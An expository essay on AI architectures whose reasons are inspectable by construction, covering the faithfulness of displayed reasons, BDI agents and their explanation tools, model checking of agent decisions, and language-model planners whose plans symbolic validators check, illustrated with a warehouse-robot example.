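# AI Architectures Whose Reasons Can Be Inspected by Construction

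## What it means for an AI's reasons to be inspectable

An AI system is inspectable by construction when its designers make every decision pass through a structure that people can read and test. This reason structure might hold stored beliefs and goals, the steps of a plan, scores for named concepts, or sentences in ordinary language. The designers intend it to determine what the system does. The main alternative is to train a system whose inner workings nobody can read, then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of it.

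Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations. The settings of these operations, often billions of numbers, are determined by training rather than by a programmer. During training, software adjusts the numbers little by little until the network's outputs on a large set of examples match what its developers want. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

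Every calculation in a neural network is formally open to view, as Zerilli (2022) points out in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. But a person can't work through those calculations from input to prediction in reasonable time, as they could with a simple linear regression. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that seeing a network's operations does not explain its output, because there are too many operations to survey and a single one does not stand for anything a person could interpret. Developers therefore tend to discover mistakes by watching them happen. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down in the middle of the highway.

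Suppose the same software had based its decisions on a list of stored beliefs. The log would have contained the entry "orange traffic light ahead", and an engineer could have seen at once that it was false. The engineer would still not know why the network that filled in the list had classified the moon as a traffic light. A reason structure often covers only the steps after perception, so perception itself can remain opaque.

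Post-hoc methods analyse a network without changing it, for instance by estimating how much each input feature contributed to an output. They are attractive because they place no limits on the network's design. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) sharply criticises such methods and favours simple, readable models for critical decisions, but concedes that readable models are hard to build for images, text and other high-dimensional data.

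### Dependence, completeness and checkability

Take a robot that carries pallets in a warehouse. It has reached the entrance to aisle 7, the shortest way to its shelf. Its camera picks up a shape halfway down that could be a person crouching or a stack of boxes. The robot can drive in or wait. If it waits, its reason could take any of these forms:

- Belief and goal: "A person may be in aisle 7. Goal: never drive towards a person."
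- Plan condition: "The step 'enter aisle 7' requires 'aisle 7 is clear', which is unconfirmed."
- Concept score: "Person present: 0.83. Stopping limit: 0.20."
- Written rationale: "The shape by the left-hand shelf could be someone crouching, so I will wait."

All four are easy to read, but none is evidence, on its own, that the robot stopped because of what it displays. Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed reason matches what produced the decision. Zerilli calls it realism or fidelity and distinguishes it from interpretability, which concerns only whether a person can understand the explanation. A clear explanation can still be wrong about what produced the decision. Sarkar (2024), for example, argues that the "explanations" language models give of their own output do not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind it.

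Faithfulness is easier to test in parts. One part is dependence, which means that the decision changes as expected when someone changes the displayed reason. In the warehouse, an engineer would overwrite the belief with "aisle 7 is empty", leave everything else alone, and see whether the robot drives in. The idea has roots in James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, which holds that explaining an event means answering questions about what would have been different if something else had been the case. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) applies this theory to machine learning.

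Completeness means that nothing outside the displayed reasons affects the decision. Philosophers often use the word more broadly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) uses it for how much of the entire causal chain behind an event an explanation covers. For a robot, that chain would include the camera and the training data. An overseer needs a narrower assurance that nothing can affect the wheels except through the displayed reason.

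Checkability means that someone other than the system can test whether a displayed reason is true and whether it supports the decision. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* summarises research finding that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it helps users verify the output, and that explanations can raise people's confidence without making their judgements more accurate.

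A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. Suppose the robot stops and prints "person near the left-hand shelf, waiting". The floor supervisor can check this message by walking over, and finds a worker there. The message is true and gives a good reason to wait, but the decision did not depend on it. The robot stopped because its battery was low, and it would have stopped even if the message had been deleted.

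If the robot instead waits when its memory contains "person" and goes when it contains "empty", its decision depends on the stored belief. The displayed reason is still incomplete if the software also makes the robot less cautious when an order is running late and the log omits orders. An engineer who only switches the belief, at a time when no order is late, may never find this out. Checkability can fail separately. A decision might pass through a single number labeled "hazard" and through nothing else, which gives both dependence and completeness, but no one can check the reason without knowing what in the aisle would make a hazard of 0.7 correct. A robot that always waits, whatever its display contains, is a trivial case of completeness without dependence.

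Completeness is harder to establish than dependence. One experiment can show that changing a belief changes a decision, but to show that nothing else influences the decision, an outside tester would have to rule out every other possible influence. A designer who makes the reason structure the only path from camera to wheels can at least argue for completeness from the architecture. This is much of the case for building inspectability in rather than adding it later.

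### Causes and reasons

A reason can be a cause of what someone does or a consideration on which they act. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) illustrates the difference with a person who oversleeps and misses a lecture. Oversleeping caused the absence, but the person didn't act on it as a consideration. If the same person visits a doctor because they constantly oversleep, oversleeping is a consideration they acted on. When a robot stops because its battery is low, the low battery explains why it stopped, but it would be odd to call it the consideration on which the robot acted. A robot's programming and surroundings always supply causal reasons for what it does. Philosophers disagree about whether a robot can also act on something it takes to favour the action.

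*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction between normative and motivating reasons to machines. A normative reason is a fact that favours an action. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent relied on, whether true or false. Someone who eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason. A robot that waits for a stack of boxes it has misclassified as a person is in much the same position.

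Dependence and completeness concern which reasons moved the system, not whether those reasons were good. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that manages a queue for donor organs by socially accepted criteria, except that it cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can see how this algorithm works, but nobody who saw it would trust it. They conclude that overseers should ask for normative reasons alone, much as an appeals court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what privately moved the judge. That conclusion seems hasty, because the algorithm's transparency makes the penalty easy to spot. An auditor who saw only the resulting queue would have to think of comparing patients by the cars they drive.

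### The argument from responsibility

Baum and colleagues argue that a human overseer needs a system's motivating reasons. Their argument starts from what philosophers call a responsibility gap. In their example, a company's fully automated hiring system ranks an applicant named April last because she is a Black woman. April has suffered discrimination, but no person excluded her. Baum and colleagues give two motives for closing the gap. People who can expect blame have an incentive to decide carefully, and April should be able to demand that someone acknowledge the wrong and make amends. Her case seems different from that of a natural disaster victim, who cannot justly blame anyone.

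Baum and colleagues argue that blaming the developers or the managers who bought the system often fails. Many people contributed, none of them may have been able to foresee this particular output, and the system may have been the least biased one that anyone could build. So they want a human in the loop who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision. In their example, this is Herbert, a human resources manager.

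Herbert's presence is not enough, because people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description (the epistemic condition on responsibility). Someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. If Herbert follows a biased recommendation from an accredited system without seeing its basis, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

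The argument is stronger when the system's recommendation conflicts with Herbert's judgment. Herbert has put April in his top three on good but inconclusive grounds, and the system has left her out. The system may be biased, or it may have found that applicants with her mix of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that an unexplained recommendation is pointless if it matches Herbert's view, and undermines the responsibility he is there to bear if it conflicts with it. They allow that a track record can sometimes settle the disagreement, but often neither Herbert nor the system has the better one, and in hiring it is hard to establish who was right.

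Herbert needs the system's reasons, rather than another kind of explanation, to find out whether he and the system disagree about the facts or about what the facts count for. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. A counterfactual explanation might state that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert still wouldn't know whether the system counted the bribe as a mark against her character or only stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour, and he might accept one of these and reject the other. A reason explanation would state the role and weight of each fact.

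Buijsman argues that accurate advice does not automatically produce accurate decisions, in response to some philosophers' view that an accurate system needs no explanation. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and could revise their answers after seeing the output of a system that was right 86% of the time. Their final answers were 53.9% correct, compared with 55.5% for a group without the system, and when they disagreed with the system they kept their own answer 72% of the time. This supports Baum and colleagues' claim that unexplained advice fails when people disagree with it, but it does not show that reasons would have fixed the problem.

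The argument also fits some systems better than others. Baum and colleagues accept that extreme time pressure or very low stakes can justify leaving a responsibility gap open. The warehouse robot may have half a second to brake, which is too short for a supervisor to weigh its reasons. Instead, people approve the robot's goals and conditions beforehand or read its log after an incident.

### Whether a machine's reasons are reasons

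Nothing so far requires a reason structure. Baum and colleagues think that reason explanations are possible even for black boxes. They define a machine's motivating reason loosely, as information that plays a certain role in determining its output, whether or not the machine is aware of it. For an opaque network, they suggest building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations on similar inputs and taking the reasons from that system. Zerilli takes a related view, drawing on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent. We can predict a chess computer much more easily by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its circuits. Zerilli argues that an explanation with roughly this structure is often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, if it also tracks the system's behaviour.

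Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both proposals, arguing that explanations of black boxes fit neither of the two main families of philosophical views about reason explanations. On causal or dispositional views, reasons are grounded in states of the agent, and it is unclear how a black-box model's states could amount to taking something to count in favour of a decision. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows what seemed good about the decision from the decider's perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions about why the decider thought this worth doing, and the decider must have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. Graff concludes that these methods are better understood as giving causal explanations, and that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on a system too much.

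Causal explanations have a value of their own. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opaque algorithms used in life-changing decisions can keep people from shaping their lives according to their own goals. April would be better off knowing which facts lowered her rank, even if nothing in the system counts as a reason.

One reply to Graff is that humans are hardly better. In one experiment, psychologists asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then, by sleight of hand, showed them the photograph they had not picked. Most did not notice, and they sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. But human reasons also have what philosophers call a regulative role. A person who gives a reason commits to acting in line with it, and other people complain if they don't. In follow-up studies, participants who were shown the same pairs again kept choosing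 the face they had defended. Similarly, a recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience will face questions after hiring someone with even less. A post-hoc explanation does not constrain the network in this way. If it cites a prisoner's age when the model used ethnicity, it will stay wrong until a programmer intervenes.

If a robot's decisions really depend on its stored goals, a supervisor who reads the goal "never drive towards a person" today has grounds for predicting how the robot will behave tomorrow. The goals affect its decisions mechanically, without the robot feeling any pressure to be consistent.

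This affects how far Graff's objections, which concern black boxes, apply to systems with explicit goals. In its belief-and-goal form, the robot is built like a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. On the causal view, it now has a definite state, the stored goal, and a definite rule by which the goal and the belief together produce waiting. An engineer can point to both and edit either. That removes much of the obscurity, though a critic can still doubt that a line in memory means the robot treats anything as counting in favour of waiting. On the interpretative view, the robot also does better, up to a point. Its log shows that it waited because a person might have been in the aisle, and that this mattered because it has the goal of not driving towards people. The log does not record why it has that goal, so that explanation has to come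 from the designers.

The objection remains stronger against some other forms of reason. A concept score is something like a belief without a goal. A written rationale sounds the most human, but an opaque network writes it. Unless tests show that the system's decision depends on the rationale, the recognisable concerns may exist only in the text.

Some philosophers would deny that even the robot with stored goals has reasons. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) starts from Robert Brandom's view that speakers can be held responsible for what they assert. It argues that machines cannot give reasons because they are not moral agents and cannot bear responsibility. On this view, storing a goal in readable form would not change that. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) also draws on Brandom, but concludes that an AI system can count as a reason-giver if it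 can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, however complex its network. By that standard, a fluent language model might qualify more readily than a robot that can only print its goals.

An overseer can leave much of this unsettled. Herbert needs to know which considerations influenced the system and how much weight each had, and he can learn that whether or not the system is an agent. Still, the vocabulary of reasons carries a risk. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) observe in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that once a system appears to act for a reason, people will interpret and judge it in normative terms. A supervisor who reads "goal: keep people safe" in the robot's log may expect the robot to stop for a worker on a ladder above the aisle, even though its program only looks for people on the floor.

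## Agents programmed with beliefs, goals and plans

The BDI design began as a theory about people. The philosopher Michael Bratman described humans as planning agents, who have beliefs about the world, desires about how it should be, and intentions, which are commitments to act on some of those desires. A person can want to spend the same evening at work and at the cinema, but can't sensibly intend to do both. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later defined the three notions in formal logic, and a family of programming languages based on them followed. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) trace this history in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* and stress that an agent's beliefs are its own view of its surroundings, which may be partial or wrong.

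The usual argument for building machines this way starts from how people explain what they do. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues draw on the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people refer to beliefs, desires and "valuings", meaning their likes and dislikes for an action or its outcome. People explain robots in the same terms, so Winikoff and colleagues infer that a robot will be easier to understand if it explains itself that way too. A separate program could describe a neural network in these terms, but only a BDI agent can explain an action by citing the entries it looked up to choose it.

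In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue that an autonomous system often replaces a pilot or an operator, so the people who certify it want to know whether it would make the same decisions as that person, given the same information. After an accident or a near miss, they need a report of what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve. Dennis and colleagues think the most important thing to verify is that the system never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Nobody can check this unless the program stores its beliefs separately from its choices.

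### One decision cycle

Programmers write a BDI agent as a library of plans. In AgentSpeak, a language that reduces the BDI model to its essentials, each plan has a trigger, a condition and a body of steps to carry out. The warehouse robot waiting at aisle 7 could run on three plans:

```
+!reach(shelf) : clear(aisle7)
    <- drive_through(aisle7); stop_at(shelf).

+!reach(shelf) : possible_person(aisle7)
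    <- wait(5); !reach(shelf).

+possible_person(aisle7) : driving(aisle7)
    <- brake.
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the condition between the colon and the arrow, and the steps after the arrow. The trigger `+!reach(shelf)` means the robot has acquired the goal of reaching the shelf, and `+possible_person(aisle7)` means it has acquired the belief that a person may be in the aisle.

Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, set out the decision cycle in pseudo-code. For the robot, it would go like this:

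1. The program reads the sensors. The camera software reports a possible person in aisle 7.
2. The program compares the report with its stored beliefs. It adds `possible_person(aisle7)`, which is new, and deletes any belief that the sensors no longer support. Each change creates an event, and so does each new goal.
3. The program picks one event, here the goal of reaching the shelf, and finds the plans with a matching trigger. The first two plans match.
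4. It discards any plan whose condition does not hold. The robot has no belief that the aisle is clear, so only the second plan remains.
5. It commits to this plan by adding it to its intentions, then carries out the next step of one intention. The robot waits for five seconds.

The last step of the plan sets the same goal again, so the robot keeps waiting until its beliefs change. When a step is a goal, the program finds a plan for it and stacks that plan on top of the current one. An intention is therefore a stack of half-finished plans, with the original goal at the bottom.

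Replacing the belief `possible_person(aisle7)` with `clear(aisle7)` would send the robot into the aisle, so the decision depends on that belief. The beliefs and plans may not fully explain the decision, however, because the cycle also calls three functions that the programmer supplies. The first picks the event, the second picks among the plans whose conditions hold, and the third picks the intention to advance. The second function could contain a rule about late orders that appears in neither the beliefs nor the plans.

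Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, takes the first plan in the file whose condition holds. Suppose a floor sensor reports that the aisle is clear while the camera reports a possible person. The conditions of both plans hold, but the driving plan comes first, so the robot drives in. A reader can find this serious mistake in four lines of code and fix it by adding `not possible_person(aisle7)` to the driving plan's condition.

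The third plan makes the robot brake when a person appears, but neither the plan nor the log contains the goal of keeping away from people. Bordini and colleagues object to this common style of programming. Their example is a robot that returns to its charging station when its battery runs low. Its real goal is to keep the charge above some level, but that goal exists only in the designer's mind. In their extended version of BDI, every plan must have an explicit goal to achieve or maintain, and reactions such as braking are written inside the plan for that goal. They built the extension into two existing languages. It lets an engineer find the purpose of the braking in the running program.

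### Answering "why did you do that?"

A log of one decision cycle after another soon becomes too long to read. To extract an answer from it, Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, represents an agent's plans as a goal-plan tree. Actions are the leaves. Every other node is a goal, and the agent achieves it either by doing everything beneath it or by choosing one of the options beneath it. The example is an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

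- Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available. The agent gets a card, goes to the kitchen and uses the machine. It can take its own card, if it has one, or borrow a colleague's.
- Office coffee, if a colleague called Ann is in her office. The agent goes there, takes a pod and makes the coffee.
- Shop coffee, if the agent has money. The agent walks to the shop, pays and collects the coffee.

Suppose the agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It also has money and could have borrowed a card, but Ann is out. When someone asks why it took its own card, Winikoff's algorithm climbs the tree from that action and collects three types of factor.

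For desires, it lists the goals above the action, but skips those that only offer a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" already implies "I want coffee". For beliefs, it lists the conditions that allowed the action and the goals above it, together with the failed conditions that ruled out other options. If the agent had done something earlier that also needed a condition, that condition would count too, unless a previous action had brought it about. For valuings, the algorithm looks at each choice on the way up and records that the agent preferred the option it took to any other option that was open. The full answer has six factors:

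| Factor | Why it is in the full answer | Kept for "instead of a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | No |
| Belief: I have my own card | Condition of the action | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Condition of kitchen coffee | No |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Ruled out office coffee | No |
| Valuing: own card over a colleague's | Both cards were available | Yes |
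| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | The agent had money for the shop | No |

People who ask why someone did something often have an alternative in mind. When the question is "why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?", the algorithm removes everything that applies equally to both actions. Either card would have served the goal of getting coffee from the kitchen, so the algorithm removes that goal, its condition, and the reasons for rejecting the office and the shop. It keeps the lowest choice that the two actions share, where they diverge. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

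How much a contrastive answer leaves out depends on the alternative. If the question were "why did you take your own card instead of going to the shop?", the same rules would keep all six factors, because the two actions diverge at the top of the tree. If the question names no alternative, the algorithm combines the answers for every action that could have been taken instead. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each to see how much shorter contrastive answers are in general. Once full answers had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stopped growing. Shorter answers may matter to users, because in Winikoff's study with human participants, full explanations sometimes left people less confident in the system than no explanation did.

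A tree can't distinguish between repetitions of an action. If the warehouse robot waits six times, an overseer may want to know why it waited the fourth time. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues attach a time to every factor and compute the answer from a record of the agent's beliefs, the plans it adopted and the steps it took. A separate program computes the answer afterwards, so the explanation is in one sense post-hoc, but the program uses the conditions the agent checked rather than inferring them from behaviour. Its answers can still be incomplete, because it leaves out the conditions and effects of any ordinary code that nobody has described.

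Valuings are the least reliable part of these answers. In the coffee example, if the agent's designer has annotated each option with its quality, price and distance, the program can explain that it chose kitchen coffee for being cheaper and closer. *AgentSpeaX* does not specify where a preference comes from. It may come from the designer's priorities, from some evaluation of the plans, or merely from their order in the file, in which case "I preferred X to Y" means only that X came first. For Jason programs, Winikoff and colleagues therefore cite a preference only when they have further information about it.

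In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari explain an agent's choice of plan by finding the moment when the alternative became impossible. In their example, a household robot orders beer online instead of fetching one from the fridge. Their program compares the conditions of the two plans, finds that only fetching requires beer in the fridge, and searches the log backwards for the event that deleted the robot's belief that beer was there. The owner learns that the robot reached the fridge and found it empty.

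An agent with explicit plans can also answer questions about things it has not done. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, imagine a nuclear inspector who asks a robot, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The agent evaluates the instruction without moving and reports the condition that blocks it, such as the waypoint being too close to a drum of waste. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built this design. An inspector could use it to test safety rules one by one before anyone attached the software to a robot.

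### Proving what an agent will do

Questions of this sort cover only the situations that someone thinks to ask about. A model checker tests whether a statement is true in every possible run of a program. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for BDI agents, including those written in Gwendolen, a language similar to AgentSpeak but designed for verification.

AJPF runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine. Whenever more than one thing could happen next, it saves the program's state, follows one possibility, then goes back and follows the others. Sensors are a major source of these branches, so Dennis and colleagues first list the reports that the agent could receive, and AJPF tries every combination of them. Because this covers anything the sensors could report, AJPF needs no theory of how the world behaves. A run may go on forever, but the search ends because the agent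 can be in only finitely many different states.

If AJPF finds a run in which the statement is false, it returns that run as a counterexample. Suppose an engineer rewrote the warehouse plans in Gwendolen, kept the rule of taking the first plan that applies, and used AJPF to try to prove that the robot never sets off down an aisle while it believes a person may be there. The search would reach the case where the two sensors disagree, even if the engineer had not thought of it.

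The statements combine logic about time with logic about the agent. □ means "at all times", ◇ means "at some time", and **B** means "the agent believes". Other operators cover the agent's goals, intentions and actions. For safety, Dennis and colleagues use □**B**¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. AJPF can prove this without a model of the physical world, although it is a weaker claim than the obvious one, □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens.

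They show how to get from beliefs back to the world with a simulated robot that searches rubble for a trapped person. The rubble is a grid of three squares by three. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will actually find the person, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions:

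- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the same square as one.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

A theorem prover derived the conclusion automatically from these assumptions. The proof fails without the last one, because the person might always be somewhere else when the robot arrives. Listing the assumptions makes it easy to see which would not hold in a real rescue.

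Model checking can also verify how an agent chooses between bad options. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, programmed a simulated taxi that sometimes cannot avoid hitting one of the obstacles around it. They proved that it always chooses an obstacle that would cause low damage if there is one, and otherwise one that would cause moderate damage if it can.

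Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, applied the method to a physical robot, a four-wheeled vehicle for inspecting nuclear waste stores. Conventional navigation software, which nobody has verified, drives the vehicle. A separate Gwendolen agent monitors the distance to the nearest obstacle and can override the navigation. The agent has a single plan: when it acquires the belief `too_close`, it sends a stop command and then adds the belief `stopped`. AJPF proved this statement:

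□(**B** too_close → ◇**B** stopped)

In words, whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The safety requirement was stricter, since the robot had to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

The proof falls short of this requirement. AJPF can't express deadlines, so "immediately" became "eventually". Ordinary Java code turns the laser readings into the belief `too_close`, and the proof covers only what happens once that belief exists. It would still hold if a dirty sensor missed a drum. The belief `stopped` is even weaker evidence, because the agent adds it as the last step of its own plan without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. The proven statement would still be true if the motors failed to respond and the robot hit the drum.

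Benjumea and colleagues closed part of this gap with a second proof, which shows that a model of the code between the agent and the wheels sends a speed of zero whenever the agent has requested a stop. They also moved cones and barrels into the robot's path in a laboratory, and the robot stopped every time. They point out that a stationary robot may still be unsafe if it has stopped next to a hazard.

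An engineer could have reached the same conclusion without a model checker by reading the agent's one plan. Model checking is more useful when dozens of plans interact, but it must then search many more runs. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes AJPF as particularly slow.

### Learned perception, selection and planning

Everything so far assumes that a person wrote the plans and the rules for choosing among them. Researchers increasingly give these jobs to neural networks. Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed, 50 use language models in some way.

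A BDI agent always needs something to turn measurements into beliefs, so perception is the easiest part to hand over to machine learning. In satellite software that Dennis and colleagues verified, a separate component converts figures such as "fuel pressure 65.3" into statements such as "a thruster is broken". An engineer can look up the threshold if a programmer wrote that component. A neural network that classifies camera images has no such rule to read, may be overconfident, and may even have learned the wrong meaning for a symbol.

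Luckcuck and colleagues limit this damage, however, by confining neural networks to tasks like image classification and leaving executive decisions to the BDI agent. They suggest that the robot could show its operator a picture of the obstacle along with its explanation, so that the operator can check the belief without understanding the network. AJPF's proofs about decisions still hold because they already cover every combination of reports, but the assumption that the sensors are correct becomes harder to defend.

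Learned plan selection harms explanations more. Some agents in Agiollo and Omicini's survey choose among applicable plans using a learned estimate of reward, and others use a neural network. The log still records which plans were available and which one the agent took. In the coffee example, four of the six factors would be as sound as before, but the two valuings would rest on numbers that nobody can interpret. One of these valuings is among the two factors in the contrastive answer.

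Proofs can also remain valid after this change if an engineer sets the model checker to try every plan whose condition holds, as if the selector might choose any of them. A statement that passes this test is true whatever the network has learned. But an agent that is safe only because its network always chooses well will fail the test, so the programmer has to write the safety limits into the plans' conditions.

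Some designs go further and leave the beliefs inside a neural network. These agents have beliefs only in a loose sense, since there are no entries to read or change. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with older systems that had a "tell" operation, which added a fact to a permanent store. A language model has no equivalent. A user can put a fact in the prompt, which affects only the current session, or a developer can retrain the model, which is expensive and may change much else. An engineer who wants to test dependence by overwriting "person" with "empty" has no single place to do it.

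Machine learning is most often used to write the plans, which programmers otherwise have to write slowly by hand. In 51 of the surveyed papers, a model generates them. Agiollo and Omicini found that only a few of these papers produce plans in a rigorous symbolic form, while most produce ordinary text. A plan such as "go down the aisle carefully once it looks safe" is easy to read, but it has no condition that a program can check against the agent's beliefs. Some other process has to decide whether the aisle "looks safe", and if that process is the language model, an opaque network is again making the decision.

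A language model could instead write its plans in AgentSpeak, with explicit triggers and conditions. The decision cycle would then treat them like any other plans, and the log would correctly record which condition led the robot to act, but not why the model wrote the plan or gave it that condition. Explanation tools would also need changes. *Ex-Plan* assumes that the plan library stays fixed once the agent has started, and *AgentSpeaX* warns that generated plans may be harder to trace because they lack a stable symbolic structure.

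Earlier proofs would no longer cover the agent either. A new plan can outrank a verified one or change a belief that a verified plan relies on, so someone would have to check the whole library again each time the model added a plan. One way to avoid this is to generate plans by logic. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) presents a tool that derives AgentSpeak plans from a formal statement of the goal, taking into account what other agents might do. Someone must also describe the setting formally, and people often use a language model to avoid writing such descriptions. The alternative is to let the model propose plans and check each one before the agent acts on it. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in limited settings such as household robotics, but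 not the plans of 50 to 500 or more actions that software engineering or open-ended web browsing can require.

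## Neural networks whose proposals a symbolic planner or checker must accept

A language model can propose a plan for almost any task, but the plan may contain an impossible step. One remedy is to have a program with explicit rules decide whether each plan is valid. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati is a leading advocate of this approach. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, and are more useful as a source of candidate plans for outside programs to test.

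Kambhampati and colleagues report that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for standard test problems ran without errors and reached the goal. The rate fell further when experimenters disguised the names of objects and actions, which makes no difference to conventional planning software. They took this as a sign that the models were recalling similar plans rather than working out new ones. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own answers made it worse at graph-colouring puzzles, because it did not recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

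A sound checker never accepts an invalid plan, whatever produced it, so the case for using one holds even for newer models, which plan far better than GPT-4 did. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) illustrates this with a program that outputs random strings. Paired with a sound checker, the program might eventually produce a correct answer, and the checker would reject every wrong one, but the process would be far too slow to use. A better network proposes valid plans more often.

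### Checking a plan step by step

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a planning problem as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, G, A, f⟩. S is the set of possible world states, s₀ is the starting state, G is the set of states that satisfy the goal, and A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. The function f maps a state and an action to the next state.

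A plan is a list of actions. It is executable if each action's preconditions hold in the state the previous actions produced, and valid if the final state also satisfies the goal. A plan in which the robot drives to the right shelf and never unloads is executable but not valid.

Most planning software reads problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file contains the general rules, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. For the warehouse robot, the domain file might include this action:

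```
(:action drive-through
  :parameters (?a - aisle)
  :precondition (and (at-entrance ?a) (clear ?a))
  :effect (and (at-shelf) (not (at-entrance ?a))))
```

Suppose aisles 7 and 8 both lead to the shelf. The robot is at the entrance to aisle 7 with a pallet, and only aisle 8 is on the list of clear aisles. A language model proposes two steps, "drive through aisle 7" and "unload". PDDL treats any fact missing from the starting state as false, so the unconfirmed aisle counts as not clear, and the validator rejects the plan with a message like this: "Step 1, drive-through aisle7: unsatisfied precondition (clear aisle7)." The model then proposes a detour, and the validator works through it:

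| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | At entrance to aisle 7, aisle 8 clear, holding pallet |
| Go to aisle 8 | At entrance to aisle 7 | At entrance to aisle 8, aisle 8 clear, holding pallet |
| Drive through aisle 8 | At entrance to aisle 8, aisle 8 clear | At shelf, aisle 8 clear, holding pallet |
| Unload | At shelf, holding pallet | At shelf, aisle 8 clear, pallet on shelf |

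The validator accepts the plan because every precondition holds and the pallet ends up on the shelf. A person could do the same check by hand. VAL, a widely used validator for PDDL, works in much the same way and reports the first failing step and its unsatisfied preconditions.

The wording of a rejection affects how well the network performs. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small language models play 50 text adventure games while a validator checked their proposals. When the error message gave the place of the failure, the value found there and the permitted alternatives, the models won 42 to 44 percentage points more games than with a raw error message. Most of the gain came from listing the alternatives. In the warehouse, the message would add that aisle 8 is clear, which helps the network but means that the checker is doing some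 of the planning.

A checker must also be able to stop the system from acting. *Prefix Executability* (2026) tests a design in which a verifier can reject up to five candidate plans before the agent acts. If it rejects all five, the agent acts without an accepted plan. This is reasonable in an experiment that counts successes, but a warehouse robot built this way would have no guarantee from the verifier on the hardest tasks.

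### Three ways to divide the work

LLM+P gives the network the smallest role. A human expert writes the domain file once. A user then describes a task in English, and the language model, given one worked example, writes the problem file. A conventional planner searches for a plan, and the language model translates it into English.

The network can still make mistakes in the problem file. Without a worked example, GPT-4 used a made-up term, `empty`, to describe a five-block puzzle and did not say that one of the blocks was on the table. When given an example, it wrote a file that the planner could solve. Most of the remaining failures in Liu and colleagues' experiments came from errors in the problem file, such as a missing starting fact, that left the planner with no solution to find.

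This arrangement is attractive to an overseer because the network can influence the plan only through the problem file, which is short enough to compare with the original request, and the planner chooses every action by a known search procedure. The English version of the plan is less trustworthy because a network writes it, so the overseer should read the planner's own output.

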